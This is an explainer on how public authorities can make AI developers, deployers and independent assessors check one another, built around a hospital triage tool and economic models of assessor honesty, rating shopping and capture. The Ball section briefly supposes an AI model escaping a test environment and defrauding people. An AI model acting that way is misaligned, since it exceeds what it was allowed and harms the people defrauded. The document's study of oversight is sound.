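# How public authorities can make AI developers, deployers and independent assessors check one another

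## The four parties and the ways they can check one another

In an independent assessment of artificial intelligence (AI), an outside body tests an AI system, or examines the organisation behind it, and reports the result to people who cannot check for themselves. Governments have begun to require or encourage such assessments, for example through an audit mandate in Illinois and the European Union's AI Act. The outside body is usually a private organisation that the assessed company selects and pays, an arrangement called client-pays. An assessor hired this way may lose work if it reports bad news. A public authority that wants to rely on private assessors therefore has to arrange selection, payment, access and liability so that companies, assessors and the authority itself check one another.

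At the end of 2026, the most capable AI models work as agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks using other software. The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they have released. Methods for making such models follow their instructions, and for monitoring what they do, are still imperfect.

A developer builds an AI model or system. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers. An assessor is any outside body that tests, audits or certifies an AI system or its developer. The public authority is the legislature, regulator or agency that sets the rules and oversees the assessors.

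### A hospital buys a triage tool

Suppose a hospital in the United States buys a tool that sorts patients by urgency. Patients type in their symptoms, and the tool tells them to come in at once, book an appointment or stay at home. The company that sells the tool rents a foundation model, which is a general-purpose AI model, from a much larger company instead of training its own. It then adds its own instructions, medical reference material and safety filters.

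The hospital is the deployer. Both companies are developers, since one made the model and the other made the finished system. The tool maker is also a customer, and knows little more about the rented model than the hospital knows about the tool. The public authority is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device can be sold in the US.

Hospitals commonly buy AI tools from outside developers. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from a national survey that 77% of US hospitals in 2025 used generative AI, which produces text or images. Of those, 85% had tools from third-party developers, meaning developers other than the hospital itself or the supplier of its patient-record software. About a third of all hospitals had a chatbot for patients.

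The example is ahead of the market in one respect. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it gives patients individual diagnoses or treatment recommendations, but the agency did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. However, in March 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to a generative AI application for patients from the company RecovryAI.

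The tool can understate or overstate how urgently a patient needs care, and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's account of a discussion paper that the FDA released in August 2026, covers both errors. Understating urgency may delay care that a patient needs. Overstating it sends people to hospital unnecessarily, takes up staff time and frightens patients, who may trust the tool less the next time.

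### Why the hospital and the state cannot see the risk

Before it signs, the hospital can try the tool on old cases, which catches common mistakes but misses rare ones. If the tool gets through 1,000 realistic cases without a dangerous answer, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of clean tests.) With 50,000 users a year, that would mean 150 patients getting a dangerous answer. Nobody can test every input that patients might type, as FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) acknowledged, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer.

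The tool may also change after the sale, because the model company may update the model and the tool maker may rewrite the tool's instructions or filters. A good result in January may therefore not hold in March. The FDA has long held that a device maker using ordinary bought-in software gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety. It sees a similar difficulty with foundation models, because the device maker may struggle to learn about their architecture, training methods and data.

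The model company's publications fill only part of the gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies with the most capable models. It notes that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because details of how a safeguard works can help people break it, and a company has commercial reasons to protect its designs.

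The state has more power than the hospital but often has no more information. MedTech Dive, a trade news outlet, reported that the FDA may be as unable as the tool maker to find out how a third-party model works. The agency's discussion paper suggests a remedy, the "foundation model device master file". The model company would voluntarily send the FDA confidential information, such as known failure modes, the origin of training data and commitments about updates. With the model company's permission, a tool maker could then refer to the file in its application without ever reading it. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to how drug regulation handles a gel capsule maker that does not want to share its ingredients. The file would not clear the model for any medical use, and the tool maker would still have to show that its own product is safe.

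Poor information also distorts the market. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. If hospitals cannot tell the two apart, they have no reason to pay more for the careful developer's product, and that developer loses sales. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues give it as one reason for outside audits.

### The same problem with the assessor

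An assessor could examine things that the hospital cannot. But a hospital that cannot judge a triage tool will also struggle to judge whether the assessor tested it properly, asked for the right records or left out an awkward finding. An unreliable report may leave the hospital worse off than no report, because the hospital will stop checking the tool itself. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the quality of assurance services in the British market as "currently unclear". It adds that the firms being assessed may be unwilling to share the information that assessors need.

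Independence is part of the answer, and it comes in degrees. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of testing and certification, sorts assessments by who performs them:

- A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides the product. An outside consultant who acts for that organisation and under its control still counts as first-party.
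- A second-party assessment comes from someone with an interest in using the product, such as the hospital.
- A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

The standard defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. This definition does not mention payment, so a laboratory that the tool maker picks and pays can qualify as a third party. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) offers a more searching test, which is whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the assessor examines, what questions it may ask and how much it may disclose.

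Self-assessment has its own merits, because insiders have the records and know the system. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, judged internal evaluation the more mature practice at the time. It also warned that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be.

Even a fully independent assessor of the triage tool would have to deal with the foundation model on which the tool is built. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on. The hospital therefore depends on a chain of assessments, and it has no contract with the foundation model's developer.

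### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation and licensing

People often use these words interchangeably, as Bogen complains, although they promise different things.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For the triage tool, an assessor might run 2,000 written cases and count how often the tool sends home a patient who needs emergency care. The FDA's discussion paper outlines a fuller version that borrows from how clinicians are trained. The developer would fix the scope, scoring rules, expert judges and pass marks in advance, run the finished product through a set of benchmarks, and then confirm the result in realistic conditions. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the tool runs alongside staff without affecting patients' care.

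An audit checks an organisation's claims and practices against a stated standard. If the tool maker claims that a doctor reviews every missed emergency within a day, the auditor asks for the review records. ISO/IEC specifies that the requirements must exist before the audit starts, so "audit" is a poor word for an open-ended search for unknown dangers.

Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a product or organisation meets a standard. It is not in itself a legal guarantee, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. A buyer has to check what the certificate covers. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which sets standards for US hospitals, announced a certification for the responsible use of AI. It covers a hospital's governance, not individual AI products, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, so a certified hospital could still run a bad triage tool.

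Accreditation is official confirmation that an assessor is competent. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, has been taking certification bodies through this process for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Those bodies check whether companies meet the standard.

A licence is permission from the state to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The FDA's review of medical devices before sale works this way, although the agency uses the terms "approval" and "clearance". High-risk devices need premarket approval. Devices of low to moderate risk go through the 510(k) route if a comparable device is already on the market, and the De Novo route if none is. The lowest-risk devices are generally exempt. A state can also license assessors. American legislators call a private assessor that a government licenses or designates an independent verification organisation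 (IVO).

### What each party can do to the others

The table lists the main checks. Refusing to buy requires only a market, but most of the other checks depend on a contract or a statute, so they differ from country to country. Where the row and column name the same kind of party, the entry describes how parties of that kind check one another.

| Who acts | On a developer | On a deployer | On an assessor | On the public authority |
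|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Switch to another model; cut off a tool maker that breaks the terms of use | Withhold technical detail; suspend the service | Select, pay and dismiss; withhold access; dispute findings; sue for breach of confidence | Appeal a refusal; seek judicial review; decline voluntary requests |
| **Deployer** | Refuse to buy; insist on audit rights and notice of updates; report faults; sue | Warn other buyers | Disregard the report; pay for a second opinion; sue over false assurance | Report incidents; complain; seek judicial review |
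| **Assessor** | Refuse or withdraw a certificate; publish findings; alert the authority; resign | Test the tool on site; refuse or withdraw a certificate | Repeat the assessment (a back-check) | Appeal a loss of accreditation; publish what the authority missed |
| **Public authority** | Demand information; fine; refuse or revoke a licence | Inspect; order a halt to use; set conditions for public funds | Accredit; order back-checks; revoke accreditation or licence | Courts review decisions; legislatures change powers and budgets |

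The hospital has the most leverage before it signs a contract. Hall Render advises companies to consider audit rights, notice of updates and help with incidents when they depend on outside models. The hospital can write such terms into its contract with the tool maker, but they bind the model company only if the tool maker has secured matching terms from it. Once the tool is running, the hospital is the only party in the chain that can see what happens to patients. It can file incident reports to alert the assessor and the FDA to failures that testing missed.

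Several of these powers can do harm as well as good. A developer that can dismiss its assessor can remove an incompetent one or punish an honest one. A company with a right to dispute findings can use it to correct factual errors or to wear the assessor down. Publication puts pressure on a company, but businesses told the NTIA that internal assessments would be less thorough if companies had to publish them. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board, and in some cases the regulator, receive the full report while the public gets a summary or redacted version.

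Fear of lawsuits can also make assessors less forthcoming. Financial auditors can be liable for false assurance, and one commenter argued to the NTIA that AI audits should therefore stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An assessor may avoid the matters of judgement on which the hospital most needs advice for fear that the hospital will sue, and may withhold bad news for fear that the developer will. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for assessors who act in good faith and follow established good practice.

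The assessors also need to be checked. The direct way is a back-check, in which a different body repeats the assessment and the authority compares the two results. Accreditation works more slowly, through the threat of losing it. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. It would be a non-profit with the power to revoke accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

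The authority may also err by being too strict, too lenient or too close to the industry. When an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, this is called capture. An appeal asks a higher official or a tribunal to reconsider a decision. In judicial review, a court asks whether the authority kept within its legal powers, followed a fair procedure and gave adequate reasons, but it usually does not reassess the technical judgement. Legal powers matter here because the FDA's discussion paper leaves open whether its ideas would fit the agency's existing authority. Public consultation lets outsiders comment earlier, and the FDA took comments on the paper until October 2026.

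Appeals and judicial review favour tool makers over patients. A tool maker knows when its application is rejected, and it has the money and motive to appeal. Patients exposed to a bad tool by a lenient decision may never learn of the decision, and a court may not let them challenge it. These remedies therefore restrain an overly strict authority better than a captured one. Legislatures, the press and published findings matter more for restraining a captured authority.

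Proposals for AI borrow mainly from three ways that older industries have combined these powers. In product certification, an assessor checks a product, such as a medical device, against a standard, and the certificate allows the product to be sold. In company audits, a company pays an accounting firm to examine its financial statements and give an opinion that investors rely on. In bank supervision, government examiners read a bank's confidential records and can order changes, mostly out of public view.

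## When theory predicts that an assessor will report the truth

Suppose the maker of the triage tool hires an assessor, which finds that the tool sends home too many patients who need emergency care. The assessor can report the problem or soften the report and give the tool a clean result. A simple economic model compares what the assessor would lose from each choice.

### The honesty condition

If the assessor reports the problem, it loses the client with probability *q*, and with the client it loses future profit worth *R*. If it issues a false clean report, somebody finds out with probability *d*, and the assessor then loses an amount *L* through damages, fines and lost business. An assessor that cares only about money will report the truth when

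*dL* > *qR*

Suppose a client is worth $4 million in future profit to an assessor, and an unfavorable report has a 50% chance of driving the client away. Reporting honestly then costs the assessor $2 million on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $20 million, a false report costs $1 million on average. The assessor therefore reports falsely, even though exposure would cost it five times what the client is worth.

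This comparison assumes that the assessor already knows the truth, treats a 5% chance of losing $20 million like a certain loss of $1 million, and has no professional pride. A conscientious assessor may report honestly anyway, giving up an expected $1 million. The gap between the two sides of the comparison measures how much an arrangement depends on such people.

A public authority can act on either side of the condition. The table changes one thing at a time.

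| Change | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of a false clean report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2m | $1m | False report |
| The authority assigns the assessor, and *q* falls to 0.1 | $0.4m | $1m | Honesty |
| Back-checks raise *d* to 0.107 | $2m | $2.14m | Honesty |
| The penalty *L* rises to $50m | $2m | $2.5m | Honesty |
| The penalty rises to $50m, but the assessor has only $30m to lose | $2m | $1.5m | False report |

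Assignment works because the tool maker can no longer replace an assessor that reports bad news. The probability *q* may not fall to zero, since the tool maker can still complain to the authority or withhold other work, such as consulting, but in this example any value below 0.25 is enough. Having the authority collect the fee and pass it on does not lower *q* if the tool maker still picks the assessor.

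The figure for back-checks is based on the authority repeating one assessment in ten and a repeat exposing a false report 60% of the time. Combined with the 5% chance of exposure by other routes, this gives a 10.7% chance that a false report is exposed. Honest reporting then has only a small advantage over shading, which honest disagreement can eliminate. If back-checks also wrongly condemn 3% of honest reports, honesty costs the assessor another $0.6 million on average, and the assessor goes back to shading. The authority therefore needs a back-check that can tell a dishonest report from a defensible one. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tried assignment and back-checks together.

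### Why larger penalties run out

An assessor cannot lose more than its assets, insurance and future profits, so these set a ceiling on *L*. Raising the fine seems the easiest remedy, because the authority only has to change a number in a statute, but raising it beyond that ceiling has no effect on the assessor's choice. With $30 million to lose, the assessor in the example stays honest only if *d* is above about 6.7%, however large the fine.

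The ceiling on an assessor's losses matters most for catastrophic harm. If a false report about a powerful model contributed to $10 billion of damage, a court might award the full sum, but the assessor would go bankrupt after losing $30 million, the same amount it would lose in a much smaller disaster. It therefore has no financial reason to take more care over the larger danger.

Rare harms also make *d* small if nobody discovers a false report until something goes wrong. If only a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand probability could expose the report, *L* would have to exceed $2 billion to outweigh the $2 million cost of honesty. Few assessors could pay that. For such risks, the authority has to find false reports before the harm occurs, or take away the client's power to punish assessors for true ones. Criminal liability for individuals can add a deterrent that does not depend on the firm's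 assets, though it too requires somebody to discover the lie.

### Other clients as a guarantee

The size of *R* depends on how hard the client is to replace. DeAngelo (1981) studied this for financial auditors in *Auditor size and audit quality*. An incumbent auditor already knows the client's business, and changing auditors takes the client time and money. The incumbent can therefore earn more from that client than a newcomer could, and the client can threaten to take this extra profit away.

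The same kind of profit from other clients gives an auditor a reason to report the truth, because an auditor that helps one client cheat may lose all the others if this is discovered. DeAngelo treats these profits as collateral and expects large audit firms to be more independent because they have more of it.

If every client is worth $4 million and exposure would drive all the others away, an assessor with six clients stands to lose $20 million. This is the *L* of the example above, and it is too little to make honest reporting more profitable than misreporting. For that, the assessor needs more than eleven clients. An assessor that specialises in the most capable AI models may never have that many, because few companies build them. One client may also be far larger than the rest, which raises *R* without adding to the collateral.

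DeAngelo's argument holds only if the other clients care whether the assessor is lax. A company that wants an easy certificate has no reason to leave a lax assessor unless hospitals, investors or the authority stop believing the assessor's reports. Assessors must also earn more than their costs. If competition pushes fees down until no client yields any extra profit, the assessor has no future profit to lose, and even a modest favour from one client could be enough to secure a clean report. An authority that brings in many new assessors to lower prices may therefore weaken reputation as a safeguard.

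### Side deals between the assessor and the company

Besides taking business away, the client can offer the assessor something, such as a consulting contract, an investment or a job for the lead assessor. If the assessor values the offer at *B*, the condition becomes *dL* > *qR* + *B*. The upper limit on *B* depends on what a clean report is worth to the client, which may be far more than the audit fee.

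The economist Jean Tirole built the standard model of such deals in 1986. A principal (here the authority) relies on a supervisor (the assessor) to learn about an agent (the company). The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would hurt the agent, and the agent offers the supervisor a secret payment to hide it. To prevent this, Tirole has the principal pay the supervisor at least as much for revealing the evidence as the agent would pay for hiding it.

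Suppose a bad report would cost the tool maker $30 million in delayed sales. Secret favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, so each dollar the company spends on them may be worth only 20 cents to the assessor. The company can then offer favours worth at most $6 million to the assessor, and the authority has to promise slightly more than that for the evidence. If delaying a frontier model would cost its developer billions, the authority would have to promise hundreds of millions. Making side deals harder, for example by banning assessors from consulting for their clients or joining them soon afterwards, reduces what the authority has to pay.

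Tirole assumed that the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. An assessor can hardly forge the record of a failed test if the authority can rerun the test, but it could invent an opinion that a developer's safeguards are "inadequate", and a large reward for adverse opinions would tempt it to do so. Tirole also assumed that secret promises are enforceable like contracts, so his model probably overstates how easily two parties can collude when neither can sue the other for breaking the deal.

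An assessor can also agree not to look for problems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes money to stop monitoring. It shows that the principal can ignore this danger when supervision costs little and is likely to turn up information. Testing an advanced AI model is often expensive and may find nothing, so the danger is harder to dismiss. An assessor that never ran the tests that might reveal dangers has no incriminating results for an inspector to find, so the authority would have to check which tests the assessor ran as well as what it reported.

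### Shopping for a favourable report

A company may get a favourable report on an unsafe tool without corrupting anybody. If honest assessors each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe tool, and their errors are independent, a company that commissions three assessments and publishes only the best has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass. With five assessments, the chance is 67%.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010 working paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models bond issuers that can shop for ratings and rating agencies that can misreport how likely a bond is to default. An agency sets its fee, receives an imperfect signal about the bond and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published. No issuer buys a bad rating, so an agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one.

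In their model, an agency that has seen a bad signal still proposes a good rating if the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. Suppose its signals are right 80% of the time and a bad bond defaults 25% of the time. A false rating then has a 20% chance of exposure (0.8 × 0.25). If exposure costs $10 million in future profit, the agency inflates any rating for which it can charge more than $2 million. This is the same honesty condition, with *d* calculated from the agency's accuracy and the bond's risk of default.

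Some investors in the model take ratings at face value, while others understand the conflict of interest. The more trusting investors there are, the more a good rating is worth to the issuer and the more the agency can charge for it. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in boom times, when investors are less careful and defaults are rarer. They also expect agencies to favour large and repeat issuers. Better rating methods make a good rating more valuable but a false one easier to expose, so their effects are mixed.

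Competition does not necessarily help. Two agencies could give investors more information than one, but they also give the issuer another chance to find a good rating. Over a broad range of the model's parameters, the market works less well with two agencies than with one. In a two-period version that derives the reputation cost instead of fixing it in advance, this holds for all parameter values. The result applies to shopping for ratings, not to competition in general. In a 2007 model by the same three economists, banks that both sold and recommended financial products misled customers less when they had to compete.

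Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they see a rating, and that every completed rating become public. Upfront payment removes the reward for proposing a good rating, and disclosure stops the issuer from hiding a bad one. They also caution that an agency paid the same fee whatever it reports has less reason to invest in accurate methods, so somebody may need to oversee the methods too. This concern also applies to AI assessors. Disclosure does not cover informal shopping, in which a company sounds out several assessors before it hires one. An upfront fee secures payment only for the current job, and a client that still chooses its assessor can take the next job elsewhere.

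These conclusions assume that, after a default, investors can always tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake. This may be much harder after an AI accident, especially if the developer has updated the AI model since the assessment.

Inflating ratings is profitable when investors trust them too readily, but issuers may shop for favourable ratings even when investors do not. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) assumes fully rational investors who cannot see which agencies an issuer has contacted. If investors know that a rating exists, the issuer has to disclose it, because they would take silence as bad news. If they do not know, the issuer can hide it. Investors allow for this on average and pay less, but they learn less about any particular bond from the published ratings and make worse investment decisions. For AI, a public register of every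 assessment that a developer commissions would deal with this problem, even if the full reports stayed confidential.

### Paying for effort when companies adapt

In the models above, the assessor gets its information cheaply. In practice, an assessor must pay for skilled staff and test tools before it can know whether a system is safe, and a company may notice whether the assessor has done so. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this for a "regulatory market", in which AI companies must buy oversight from private bodies that a government licenses.

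Each assessor in the model first decides whether to be thorough or lax. A thorough assessor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and earns one unit less profit than a lax one, which catches none. The companies see this choice before they decide how to behave. They are racing to bring out a new AI capability, and skipping safety work makes them faster but risks disaster. The interesting cases are those where companies behave safely under a thorough assessor and unsafely under a lax one.

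The researchers compared two ways for a government to pay. A "bounty" rewards an assessor only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every assessor, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the assessor missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, an assessor facing companies that adapt in this way earns the following profit:

| Payment | Thorough assessor | Lax assessor |
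|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a thorough assessor deters companies from taking risks, so it catches nobody and makes a loss. It then cuts its spending, and the companies take risks again. Under the vigilant incentive, the thorough assessor earns money for the accidents it deters. If lax assessors catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough. If they sometimes catch companies by luck, the payment has to be larger, because lax assessors then keep it more often.

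This warning against an intuitive policy also applies to rewards other than cash. Bova and colleagues point out that a rating system which favours assessors with many discoveries would work like a bounty. They also worry that bounties would encourage assessors to exaggerate or fabricate problems, as rewards for adverse opinions do in Tirole's setting. A payment that the authority withholds until it has checked the assessor's work also has a practical advantage over a fine, because the authority does not need to recover money from a bankrupt firm.

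Even the better incentive does not keep assessors thorough indefinitely. In Bova and colleagues' evolutionary game theory model, players occasionally experiment and tend to copy others who earn more. Companies sometimes drift into always behaving safely. Assessors then see no harm in becoming lax, and unsafe behaviour returns. A much larger payment keeps more assessors thorough, but it also sustains strict oversight where the risk is low and speed is valuable, which the researchers call overregulation. Overregulation is also their main objection to direct government inspection of companies. At the same detection rate, the government would deter more unsafe behaviour but slow harmless development more often.

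That objection depends heavily on whose welfare is counted. The basic version defines social welfare as the sum of the AI companies' payoffs, which leaves out harm to outsiders. When the researchers added harm to others equal to 20% of the social benefit of having new AI capabilities as soon as possible, strict oversight became much easier to justify.

The vigilant incentive also depends on the government discovering what its assessors miss. In the honesty condition, the incentive provides *L*, but *d* depends on public monitoring. Bova and colleagues accept this and recommend that governments keep their own strong capacity to monitor AI companies. They did not model collusion or capture, and they concede that a company that stands to gain enough could outbid the government's payments.

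### Who watches the authority

An authority that assigns assessors, commissions back-checks and withholds payments can use each of these tools to punish honest assessors if the industry captures it. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) explained in *Tripartism* why capture is hard to prevent through institutional design. When the same officials deal repeatedly with the same firm and have discretion, the two sides are able to build trust and solve problems without litigation, and also to trade favours. The usual protections are to rotate staff, limit discretion and give one agency several industries to oversee, but these also make honest cooperation harder.

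In their book *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a third party instead, usually a public interest group. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. For the triage tool, a patients' organisation could read the confidential assessment and go to court if the authority ignored a dangerous finding. A company that wanted to suppress the finding would then have to win over both the authority and the group.

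The proposal works only if the group has the money and expertise to use its powers, and if the company cannot capture it too. Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to compete for the role, so that a captured group risks losing its place. The proposal is harder to apply to AI because details of safeguards need to stay secret, and an authority may have good reasons to withhold some test results from a group with weak security. Ayres and Braithwaite also conclude that some forms of capture are desirable. For instance, a regulator might overlook a minor breach by a firm that does more for safety than the law requires. A third party that insisted on punishing every breach could destroy such a bargain.

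Assessors may also change the rules they apply, which none of the payoff models allows. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, describe regulation as a relationship between a regulator, an intermediary and a target. For AI these would be the authority, the assessor and the company. They identify four forms of capture:

- The company dominates the authority, which is the classic case.
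- The company dominates the assessor, for example by choosing and paying it.
- The assessor dominates the authority, which depends on its expertise when it revises the rules.
- The authority dominates the assessor, perhaps to create an illusion of action or to hide its own failings.

The third form is easy to miss because every report may be accurate. Inspection firms prefer to audit documents at a desk because it costs less than visiting the site, so they press regulators for rules they can check on paper. In AI, assessors might favour a rule requiring developers to have a written testing policy over one requiring difficult tests of the model itself. They could then report truthfully that developers comply.

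Abbott and colleagues also show why the number of assessors matters. A company that can choose among competing assessors has to capture only one of them, but it has to capture both the authority and the assessor if those two monitor each other. The framework has no payoffs or probabilities, so it can help locate a weakness but cannot predict how often a company will exploit it. In a concluding article, *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), they again stress how intermediaries are selected and by whom, which is the choice that *q* represents in the honesty condition.

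### Users who stop checking

Hospitals and patients also affect *d*, because they see failures that nobody else sees. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between AI users and the companies that build the systems. It defines trust as checking a system's output less often, whereas earlier models of AI governance mostly treated trust as a single decision about whether to adopt a system. In the repeated game, companies learn how closely users check, and competitive pressure can lead them to shift increasing risk onto users who have stopped checking.

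A hospital that stops checking the triage tool once it has a clean certificate therefore also lowers *d*, which makes a false certificate safer for the assessor to issue. The authority could counter this by requiring the hospital to keep checking a sample of cases.

Users can also watch the overseers. In a 2024 model by Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, effective regulation can emerge if users base their trust on how well regulators perform and regulating does not cost too much. Judging that performance is hard for a patient who has never heard of the assessor, but more realistic for a hospital's purchasing department.

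Recent work makes such conditions easier to inspect. *The Two Genie Game* (2026), which models how audit-based AI governance affects adoption and welfare, includes computer-checked proofs and marks which results still rest on an unproved assumption. The proofs establish what follows from the model's premises, but testing those premises requires evidence about real assessors, companies and users. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey of this research, it is still an open question when users' trust speeds up or slows down a risky race between developers, and how a public scandal changes what developers find profitable.

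## Proposals for organising private assessment under public control

Most proposals for AI assessment try to change one side of the honesty condition. Some let the company keep choosing and paying its assessor but increase what the assessor loses by making a false report. Others have someone other than the company choose and pay the assessor.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | What an assessor faces if it errs |
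|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes; the assessor sets methods | The company, from licensed bodies | The company | Suspension or loss of its licence |
| Private governance | The assessor | The company, if it opts in | The company | Loss of its licence and of its clients' legal protection |
| Frontier AI auditing | Law, industry practice and the company's own policies | The company, with limits on shopping | The company at lower levels of assurance, somebody else at higher ones | Loss of accreditation |
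| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, for assessors | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through a pooled fee | Loss of accreditation |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, through the terms of its policy | The company, among willing insurers | The company, through its premium | The cost of the claims |
| Public assessment | The public body | The law names the body | Taxpayers | Criticism from courts, legislators and the press |

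### Competing regulators with a public licence

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) start from two weaknesses in how governments now deal with AI. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, so they leave the details to industry standards bodies. Those bodies decide questions of value, such as how much danger to accept for faster innovation, but voters cannot hold them to account.

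Under one proposal, the government sets outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every company in the field must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and switch. The private regulators write rules, monitor companies and collect fines. They may also build tools, such as software that searches driving data for signs of danger.

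The best argument for this design is that it would encourage investment in methods of controlling AI. Investors put billions into AI capabilities and very little into these methods. Compulsory oversight would create paying customers for better tests, and a firm that found a cheaper way to detect a dangerous capability could sell it to every developer. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would have the incentives or the support to invent such methods.

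The proposal uses biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a date from which developers of the most capable models must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would license companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. The group would at first decide case by case what counts as high confidence, and could add numerical measures as it learned more.

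Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because a regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes the government set could lose its licence. This is convincing where bad outcomes are common enough to count. A government can compare accident rates among cars under different regulators, but bioweapon attacks are too rare to compare this way. For rare harms, the expert group would have to judge the regulators' methods or test the approved models itself by attacking them. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government needs enough expertise to make the loss of a licence a realistic threat. An agency would need specialists even to check somebody else's tests, though this takes less skill than inventing them.

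The threat also works only if other regulators can take on the clients of a failed one. Hadfield and Clark want enough companies in each field to support several regulators, and suggest that governments might cap each regulator's market share. Frontier AI may have too few developers for this. If six developers were split equally among three regulators, each regulator would have two clients, and one that helped a client cheat would have only one other client to lose.

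A precise numerical standard would leave less room for leniency, and Hadfield and Clark describe one from China. Developers there must compile test questions that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. However, developers write the questions themselves, and a 5% failure rate could be far too high for questions about weapons.

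### Legal protection in exchange for oversight

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) keeps the competing licensed bodies but makes joining voluntary. Each body writes its own safety standards and audits its member developers once a year. In return, a certified developer gains protection from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm) when a customer misuses its model. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It also remains liable for its own use of a model, for example if the model escapes from a test environment and defrauds people.

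Ball's case rests on the claim that lawsuits are a poor way to set safety rules. Judges and juries without technical expertise would set the first standards, in whatever cases happened to reach them. Claimants also tend to sue the richest company rather than the most culpable one. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a firm had caused harm with Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame.

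Ball would have the government commission that licenses these bodies revoke the licence of any that behaves negligently, to deter companies from choosing lenient ones. All the body's clients would then lose their legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $5 million a year, and losing protection would cost the developer $200 million. The developer would do better to avoid that body if choosing it raises the yearly chance of losing protection by more than 2.5 percentage points.

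The same feature makes the commission's threat of revocation less credible. Closing one body could expose several careful developers to lawsuits at once, and all of them would lobby against it. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. Developers that expect the commission to hesitate have less reason to avoid a lax certifier.

Victims may also bear the cost of a certifier's mistake. If a certifier passes a developer that was careless but not grossly negligent, people harmed by a customer's use of the model cannot recover their losses from the developer. Ball's compromise would limit full protection to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, either courts would presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or the developer would have no protection.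 This keeps some liability for the largest disasters but gives developers less reason to join.

The liability shield matters more to developers the more they fear lawsuits. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that by October 2026 the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. The administration's position could draw more developers into a voluntary scheme, but it could also make legislators less willing to offer them protection.

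Fathom, a non-profit that takes no corporate donations, has turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. In Fathom's version, a state government sets the outcomes after hearing from the public, and licensed IVOs develop technical criteria for judging whether a company has done enough to meet them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities.

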